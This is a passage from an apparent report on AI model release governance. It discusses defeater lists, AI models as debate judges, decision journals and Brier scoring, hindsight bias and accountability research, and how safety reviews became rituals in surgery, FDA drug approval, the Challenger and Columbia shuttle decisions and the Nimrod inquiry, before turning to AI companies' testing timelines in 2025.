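The case for recording defeaters rests mostly on logic, not experiments. Authors can also fill the list with doubts they know they can answer. The attackers in the debate should therefore add their own, and only someone outside the launch team should be able to mark a defeater as resolved. A long list of resolved defeaters is not in itself a sign of safety, because one unresolved defeater can matter more than many resolved ones.

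### AI models as judges

Because executives have little time, a company might let an AI model judge the debate. In Rahman's study, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

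These questions had known answers. Judging whether a safety argument is good enough is harder, and the closest test of it is the benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Models read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predict which one experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark uses 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25.

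The test may be unfair to both sides. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable had done very little reasoning. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which could be wrong. Choosing a promising project is also a different task from finding a flaw in a safety case.

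Even so, a company has no good reason yet to let a model decide which side won. A model is more useful as an extra critic, because a person can check a specific objection without trusting the model's overall judgment. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest a way to test whether a particular critic, human or AI, is useful. The company can plant errors in some old safety cases, as in the test suggested for outside assessors, and ask the critic and the usual decision-maker separately which cases are sound. If the critic does no better than the decision-maker, the company needs a different critic. If the critic does better but the decision-maker is no more accurate after reading the critiques, the company should look at whether the decision-maker is checking them.

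## Writing down forecasts and scoring them with decision journals

A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, its reasons and its forecasts, made before anyone knows the outcome. If an executive writes down a probability before and after a debate, and someone keeps both numbers, the company can later compare them with what happened. The table shows an invented entry for a model with strong hacking ability.

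| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and options | Release to vetted users on 1 March. Rejected: public release, and a six-week delay |
| Reasons | The filter survived three weeks of attacks, and hospitals need early access to fix their software |
| Dissent | One reviewer expects attackers to break the filter within a month, and would delay |
| Probabilities | 4% that the release causes serious harm; 30% that someone breaks the filter within 30 days |
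| What would change the decision | If a break works on most kinds of request, suspend access until staff have fixed it |
| Review date | 1 June |

Nobody should be able to edit the entry after the decision-maker signs it. If the team learns something in April, it adds a dated note and leaves the original 30% forecast unchanged. The entry should also list the rejected options, because a reviewer in June can judge the choice only by comparing it with the alternatives available in February.

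Many people recommend decision journals. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal*, advised writing down what you expect to happen and why. But there is almost no direct evidence that keeping a journal improves decisions. *Grading your own predictions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for such evidence that repeatedly turned up a claim that journaling makes forecasts about 19% more accurate. Other posts attributed the claim to a study in the journal *Behavioral Science & Policy*, but the essay's author, who sells a decision journal app and so is not hostile to the idea, could not find the study there or anywhere else. Researchers have tested only parts of the practice, such as recording forecasts and getting feedback on them.

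### Misremembering a forecast

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on the bias, recounts that he told some participants the British had won and others the Gurkhas had. Participants tended to think the ending they had read had been likely from the start.

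Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran another experiment that is closer to a release decision. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the students tried to recall the probabilities they had given, and their answers had shifted towards what they believed had happened. An executive who put the risk of a launch at 10% might likewise sincerely remember saying 3% after an uneventful quarter, or 25% after a bad one.

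Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replication studies, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed.

A decision journal can correct only part of hindsight bias. Psychologists distinguish three parts: misremembering a forecast, feeling that the event was inevitable, and feeling that one saw it coming. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* notes that each can occur without the others. Looking up the recorded forecast corrects the memory, but the feelings may remain. Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*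 that the answers were unrelated to whether the researchers had registered their predictions in advance (correlation −0.01). The researchers chose for themselves whether to register, so this was not a randomized trial, but the result is a reason to doubt that writing down a forecast is enough.

How a company runs the review may matter more. Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, but a specific instruction may work better. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome of an event put the probability of that outcome at 59% on average, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge it as if they did not know. Launch reviewers should therefore read the old entry and say what they would have predicted from it before anyone describes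 what happened.

### When feedback improves forecasts

Weather forecasters give a probability of rain every day and find out the next day whether it rained. Their forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. In a 1980 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people saw their hit rates after each round of questions, and most of their improvement came after the first round. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks.

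However, the case for training is weaker than the Good Judgment Project's results suggested. In 2025, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed data from the project's first two years. When they adjusted for which questions people chose and when they answered, the benefits of training shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

Accurate feedback does not always correct overconfidence. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025). The players had competed for an average of 18.8 years, and each had a public rating based on results. On average, they thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating, which meant they expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the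 rating they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were well calibrated.

A safety team that only sees how its launches turn out gets no direct feedback on its predictions. Chess players are in the same position, because they see the results of their games but nobody scores their opinion of their own ability, and they can always blame a bad tournament. Weather forecasters get feedback on the forecast itself.

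The oil industry is a closer match, because exploration wells are expensive and the results come slowly. Since 1998 companies drilling off Norway have had to report what they expected to find and what they found. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compares the two. Companies overestimated the size of their discoveries by an average factor of 2.5 in 1990–97, and by the same factor in the first ten years of compulsory reporting. For 2007–16 the factor was 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas, but the directorate had changed its method, so some of that improvement may not be real. The companies also gave ranges meant to contain the true size 80% of the time, but only 58% of oil discoveries and 47% of gas discoveries fell inside them.

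Ten years of records did not by themselves make the industry's forecasts realistic, even with billions at stake, but at least one company did better. Rudolph and Goulding, in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, found that ExxonMobil's forecasts from 1994 to 2015 were unbiased overall and separated risky prospects from safer ones, though individual wells often held far more or less than expected. Goulding worked for ExxonMobil, and the study can't show whether the forecasts were good because the company looked back at its old ones.

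### Twelve releases are too few

An AI company would learn very slowly by waiting to see which launches cause serious incidents. If it releases 12 models a year, it should expect 0.6 serious incidents a year at a true rate of 5% per release, and 1.8 at a rate of 15%. The table shows how likely each result is in a single year, assuming the releases are independent.

| Serious incidents in 12 releases | If the true rate is 5% | If the true rate is 15% |
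|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% |
| One | 34% | 30% |
| Two or more | 12% | 56% |

A year with one incident provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct, because it is about equally likely under either. A year with no incidents is nearly four times as likely under the lower rate, but a company with the higher rate would still have no incidents in one year out of seven.

With 50 releases, the company could assume its incident rate was 15% rather than 5% if it had six or more incidents. It would wrongly assume the higher rate 4% of the time if the true rate was 5%, and detect a true rate of 15% about 78% of the time. But 50 releases would take more than four years, and by then the company would be measuring the average risk of models it had mostly stopped selling. Oil explorers have the same difficulty. A simulation published by SPE Norway, a society of petroleum engineers, shows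 that even a perfect predictor's success rates look wrong over the first 10 attempts and begin to settle only around the hundredth.

A company can test its forecasts sooner when the events are more common. Suppose attackers break new filters within a month of release either 30% or 60% of the time, and the company doesn't know which. It tracks 12 releases and concludes that the rate is 60% if attackers break at least six of the filters within a month, and 30% otherwise. It will be right 88% of the time if the true rate is 30%, and 84% of the time if it is 60%.

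### Scoring a short set of forecasts

For each launch, a release team can forecast the results of pending evaluations, how long a safeguard will last, and how many incident reports will arrive. The next table shows Brier scores for six invented forecasts, where lower is better. It also shows the scores of a forecaster who knew nothing about the model and used only the rate from the company's past releases.

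| Forecast | Team | Past rate | Happened? | Team's score | Past rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will pass 70% on a new hacking test in April | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Outside evaluators will find a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Someone will break the filter within 7 days | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Someone will break the filter within 30 days | 30% | 50% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.25 |
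| Staff will confirm more than 20 reports of misuse in the first month | 40% | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Staff will have to strengthen a safeguard within 60 days | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.24** | **0.18** |

The team scored worse than the past rates would have, and only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its two worst forecasts were both too optimistic about the company's own work, one about its tests and the other about its filter. If the same thing happens at the next few launches, the decision-maker should start raising the team's estimates of such risks.

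Six forecasts are too few to show how good a forecaster is. Even over 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a fair amount of random error will beat a perfect one 24% of the time, according to a simulation cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). Six forecasts for each of 12 releases would make 72 a year, but some would overlap, since a filter that breaks within 7 days has also broken within 30.

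Someone outside the team should judge whether each forecast came true, using definitions the team wrote down beforehand. For example, the team could define how many kinds of normally refused request an attack must get the model to answer before it counts as breaking the model's safeguards. People who grade their own forecasts can easily decide that a vague one came true.

A company can also avoid being held to a forecast if the question depends on risk categories that the company can change. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for the following year, including whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median forecasts of 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. These forecasts average a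 Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI had removed that category from its framework. Forecasts should therefore concern events that outsiders can observe, or at least tests that the company has promised to run even if its policy changes.

### Rewarding good reasoning or good results

Scores also affect how people behave, because colleagues and managers will see them. People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, make no difference or make it worse. It helps most when people know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they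 don't know and who care about accuracy and how they reached their judgment.

The last condition is hard to meet at a company where everybody knows that the executive wants to launch. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to give more weight to what the people they answered to would accept than to the most accurate information.

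In the largest test of process and outcome accountability, people judged on the accuracy of their forecasts did better than people judged on their process. The Good Judgment Project ran this ten-month experiment in its fourth year with 1,850 volunteers. It judged some on their reasoning and diligence, some on accuracy, and some half on each. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier scores (from 0 to 2, where lower is better) were 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened during the year, though it was much smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages. Most psychologists have nevertheless favoured process accountability, and judging people on how they decided did reduce escalation of commitment in Simonson and Staw's experiment.

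The volunteers judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of these explanations, compared with 8.2% of those by volunteers judged on accuracy, but the changes were no more likely to improve the forecasts. A release team judged only on the quality of its documents could become better at convincing executives without becoming better at estimating risk.

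The volunteers had up to 137 questions and learned the answers to about three a month. Outcomes are a worse guide to the quality of people's judgment when there are few of them and luck plays a large part. A decision to release a model can be both highly random and politically charged. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a set of studies from 2017, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on either kind of task, and sometimes harmed it.

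The company can score people's frequent forecasts by their results, but it makes sense to judge the release decision itself by the reasoning and evidence available at the time. Someone should grade that reasoning within a week or two of the decision, before the outcome can influence the grade. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 692 people, who rated the same decision more highly if it had turned out well.

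### Writing for a future lawsuit

People who keep honest records take a personal risk, because a court may read them. In September 2017 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes about getting away from his co-founder Elon Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk later sued OpenAI, and the judge quoted the notes in her January order sending the case to trial (Fortune, 2026). She found them open to different interpretations, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*, 2026). In May Brockman had to defend them in front of a jury (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

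Those notes were about who would control OpenAI, not about a model, but a safety researcher who followed the trial could reasonably hesitate to write "30% chance that someone breaks the filter" next to a decision to launch.

Forecasters can also face blame for being wrong. In 2009, Italian earthquake experts met six days before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. A court sentenced them to six years in prison in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and an appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, attributes the 2012 judgment partly to hindsight bias. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that when critics blame an agency for both misses and false alarms, it has an incentive to make symbolic changes instead of real ones.

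Fear of blame may lead a reviewer to write a low number, so that nobody can say the company knew of the risk, or a high one to avoid being accused of failing to warn. Scoring discourages both, since reviewers can expect their best Brier scores when they report what they believe. This works only for events common enough to score, so fear of blame could still distort the entry's 4% estimate of serious harm.

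A company can reduce but not eliminate the legal risk of candid entries. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers requests for legal advice, not ordinary business records, so copying a lawyer on every entry won't reliably keep the journal out of court. Short, factual entries that record what the company did about each concern are safer. An entry with a 30% risk estimate and a list of three precautions looks much better in a lawsuit than one with only the estimate. Managers should penalise people for missing or altered entries, but never for a single forecast that turned out badly.

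### What companies already record

Much of the material for a decision journal already exists in Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's records of why it accepted a risk. The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. But the published judgments are mostly in words rather than numbers, and an incident report describes what went wrong without giving the probability anyone had assigned to it beforehand.

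No AI company appears to publish scored forecasts about its own releases. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date for the arrival of extremely capable AI, which it expected in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast properly. Individuals have been more willing to grade their own forecasts in public. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January, five months before they were due. By March, another of the author's forecasts, about how long a software task AI could complete, already looked too cautious.

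Companies could start by publishing old forecasts. A year after a launch, attackers and competitors would gain little from learning how likely the company had thought it was that someone would break the model's filter within 30 days. But if the company published all of its forecasts from that year, with the results, outsiders could judge how far to trust its next forecast.

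## How safety reviews became rituals in medicine, aviation and spaceflight

A review step becomes a ritual when people still carry it out but it can no longer change the decision. From outside it looks like any other review, with the same meetings, forms and signatures. A decision journal can record what reviewers concluded, but that conclusion is of little use if the company would have launched the model whatever they found.

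A safety review is a ritual if finding a problem would not change the decision. Constant approval doesn't prove this, since everything the reviewers examined may have been safe, and outsiders can seldom observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from hospitals and drug regulators, where researchers could compare many cases, and from three fatal accidents after which investigators read the files.

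### Procedures that drift away from the work

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why useless procedures survive. Organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, customers and funders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. If a procedure gets in the way, managers would lose outside support by dropping it and slow everyone down by following it fully. So staff keep producing the documents but otherwise work as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

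Decoupling can happen even when everyone is honest. It depends on people trusting that everyone else is doing their job, and on nobody inspecting the work closely. For example, a safety reviewer may assume that the testers checked their results, while the testers assume that the reviewer would have spotted any mistake.

Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that the gap between records and practice should be widest where outsiders demand the records and nobody watches the work. They did not measure this gap, but surgical checklists come close to a test of the theory.

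### The checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through some aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others get team members to talk to each other, for example by having everyone give their name and role.

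*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and found that deaths fell by almost half. Ontario's health ministry then announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one, and found hardly any change.

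| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Help with adoption | A local leader, support from management, feedback on weak points, and a visit from the researchers | Guidance materials; 97 hospitals ran some kind of programme, but the province required no team training |
| Who recorded use | Trained data collectors and clinical teams, who recorded six specific safety steps | The hospitals themselves, which reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |
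| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not statistically significant) |

One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without using the checklist. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to develop it, writes in *When checklists work and when they don't* that British hospitals also reported almost universal adoption after a mandate, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in 9% of cases. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, interviewed in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), thinks Ontario's hospitals meant well but underestimated the task. He believes the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. That requires surgeons to change how they treat their colleagues, which a ministry cannot order them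 to do.

Another explanation is that the checklist never had such a large effect. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were following their results. One hospital carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication in the operating room might explain the drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

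*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) presents both sides of the question. The sceptics, David Urbach and Justin Dimick, noted that the only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found no significant fall in deaths. It did find fewer complications, but left out patients whose teams had not complied. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but not across the state as a whole. The hospitals that completed it may have been the ones that would have improved anyway. Alex Haynes and Gawande accepted that the programmes work best for teams able to improve, but replied that even motivated teams need tools. They also cited Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a well-supported national programme, with no such fall among patients who did not have operations.

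The two sides also disagree about whether Ontario's study was large enough. Urbach's team says it was, with more than 200,000 procedures, while Gawande says three months of mostly low-risk operations could not reveal a realistic benefit. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it was large enough to rule out anything like the halving in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth having.

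Even actually using a checklist may not have a large effect. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* describes a British audit of 965 patients in which training raised checklist use from 7.9% to 96.9%. Complications fell only from 8.5% to 7.6%, which could easily be chance in a group that small.

So Ontario's figures can't show how much of the disappointment came from decoupling and how much from exaggerated hopes, but the ministry could learn almost nothing from a 98% compliance rate about whether patients were safer. An AI company that counted its completed pre-mortems would have the same problem, and would learn more by having someone sit in on a few sessions and note whether anyone raised an awkward point and what happened to it.

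### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A safety review can become less effective without becoming a mere ritual. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions, now ten months for most new drugs and six months for priority ones.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But the estimates were very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for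 withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

Three FDA employees, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the data in a letter to the journal and argued that the association was not robust. Carpenter's team corrected its data, repeated the analysis and stood by its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer study that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation. A 2017 study by Lanthier, Nardinelli and others challenged the original finding again, so the dispute is not settled.

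Evidence from other countries makes the general idea more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals around dates that have no legal force. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. In the United States and the European Union, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The excess was larger in years with a busier December.

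Differences between the drugs themselves do not seem to explain the December effect. Cohen and colleagues found that December's drugs were no more novel than others, and that the effect remained after adjusting for disease and market size. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for December either. When the researchers grouped American drugs by the month in which a decision was due, rather than the month it came, those due in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. This is still a correlation, and reports of adverse effects depend on how many people take a drug and how many doctors report problems.

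Cohen and colleagues think hurried reviewers lean towards approving drugs rather than rejecting them because everyone can count approvals, but nobody sees the harm a rejected drug would have done. Companies and patients also protest against rejections, while few people campaign against approvals. Reviewers at AI companies seem to face a similar imbalance (see the earlier comparison of a false go with a false no-go).

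The FDA turns down about four in ten applications, so its review is not a ritual. The studies suggest that the same reviewers, applying the same rules, may be less careful when a deadline is close. They don't show that deadlines do more harm than good, because faster approval also helps patients who need the drug. As one remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators look again at a drug approved during a rush before it goes on sale. An AI company could do the same with any model that its reviewers approve in the last few days before a planned launch. Waiting a week would do little harm compared with publishing weights that the company can't take back.

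### Who had to prove what before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

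NASA managers disputed the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer for about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they rejoined, the company recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

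Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. This reversal matters because most evidence falls short of proof in either direction. Suppose a launch normally goes ahead only if people are 95% sure it is safe. If critics instead have to be 95% sure it is unsafe, every launch with an estimated risk between 5% and 95% would go ahead instead of being stopped, even with no new information about the rocket.

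The engineers' case was also weaker than it needed to be. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Because these included a warm flight as well as the coldest one, temperature did not seem to explain the damage. The commission looked at all the earlier flights and found damage on three of the 20 with O-rings at 66°F or above, and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. The information was available that night, but no one had put it together. A decision red team with a day to work might have done so.

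*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that managers followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had repeatedly found damage to the seals, judged it acceptable and flown again, until damage that the design had never allowed for seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, a stricter rule about holding reviews would not have helped, because NASA already held them. Thiokol's initial advice against launching also went no higher than middle managers. The commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about it.

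### Columbia and the attempt to give engineers power

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off on a flight in October 2002, managers asked for an analysis but postponed its due date until after Columbia's mission. Engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

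The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They could not do this without photographs of the possible damage, and managers saw no need for photographs without proof of danger. The board also described schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

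NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after Challenger, but the board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and control of the technical requirements. Programme managers could no longer waive those requirements on their own and would have to persuade the authority's engineers to grant an exception.

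Such independence lets officials object to a launch but doesn't guarantee that they will stop it. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both declared themselves "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

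The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as 24 successful flights hadn't proved that the O-rings were sound. But the process was much better than Challenger's, because the decision-maker had heard the objection, everyone knew who had accepted the risk, and there was a plan in case the critics were right. A review can be more than a ritual even if independent reviewers have no veto, provided that the decision-maker has to confront what they found.

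### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's design and later modifications had created this danger decades earlier.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way of documenting what they already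 knew.

Their belief affected the work at every stage. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE presented the task as finished in 2004, although it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved it without reading BAE's reports. Each organisation could point to the involvement of the other two, the kind of mutual trust that Meyer and Rowan described.

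Most of Thiokol's engineers knew about the O-ring problem and argued over it. The Nimrod's safety case prompted hardly any argument, because the people writing it were not looking for a reason to ground the aircraft. A right to object would have made little difference there, but a list of defeaters might have helped. An entry such as "fuel could reach the hot pipe during refuelling", marked open, would have been harder to overlook than one of many unfinished hazard assessments in a long report.

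Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job is to find dangers. He also wanted them to be short and written largely by the people who operate the equipment. Nobody seems to have tested whether a new name changes what authors look for. Shorter documents have a clearer advantage, because an independent reviewer is more likely to read them.

### Signs that a review has become a ritual

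These cases suggest several signs that an outsider, or a company's own board, could look for. They do not all have equally good support.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates fixed before the review | Drug approvals; Columbia | Data on thousands of approvals, but correlational and partly disputed; one case report |
| Near-perfect completion records that nobody checks | Surgical checklists in Ontario and Britain | Data: reported use was close to universal, while observers in Britain found poor use |
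| Reviews that never change anything | Nimrod | Case report |
| Reviewers who depend on the launch team | Columbia; Nimrod | Case reports |
| Objections that get no written reply from the person who decides | Challenger | Case report |
| Critics who have to prove danger | Challenger; Columbia | Case reports |

In all the case reports, investigators went looking for faults after a disaster, which weakens the evidence. Organisations that never had an accident may show the same signs, but nobody has counted how many do. Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time. The signs are therefore reasons to examine a review more closely, but they do not prove that it is worthless.

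The most easily measured sign that a review has become a ritual is that it never changes anything. Suppose a working review would alter one launch in five, by moving the date, adding a safeguard or limiting access. The chance of ten reviews in a row without a change is then 11% (0.8¹⁰), and the chance of 20 in a row is about 1%. A board should start asking questions after ten unchanged launches, and after 20 it should assume something is wrong unless it finds a better explanation.

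A launch team that expects tough reviewers will fix problems before the meeting, so a very effective review could approve every launch. The board should therefore also count changes made in the weeks before the review, and ask the team which of them it would have skipped if no review had been coming. It should count only changes that took substantial work or delayed a launch. If every review ends with a few edits to the documentation and none has ever delayed a launch, the reviewers may have learned to request only what the company will accept.

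Launch dates need similar care, because every company has to set them in order to plan. A provisional date does little harm if people expect it to move. A company can check this by comparing its original launch dates with the actual ones and asking whether safety findings caused any of the delays. If launches often slip for marketing or engineering reasons but never for safety, the safety reviews are not affecting the schedule, even though it can change.

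A board can find out whether reviewers depend on the launch team by asking who sets their pay, who appoints them and who can end their contract. But formal independence is not enough, since QinetiQ was a separate company and still approved a report it had not read. The board should also ask one of the reviewers to explain the weakest part of the latest safety case without notes, which someone who has read it closely will be able to do.

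## Release decisions at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

A board can question its company's reviewers, but outsiders have to rely on the cases that become public. Most of the well-documented cases are from 2026, when Anthropic restricted one model and OpenAI delayed one and cancelled another. The public record shows what each company decided and roughly what evidence it had, but rarely who argued for what.

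### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had several months with earlier models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

This defence is fair for tests that a computer can run overnight, but weaker for abilities that people discover only after working with a model for some time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered two months into testing.

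The report relied on unnamed sources and doesn't show that OpenAI released a model it should have held back. But short testing can lead a company to make that mistake without anyone overruling a warning. If testers run out of time before they find a dangerous ability, reviewers have no evidence of it to discuss.

### Mythos Preview and the US government

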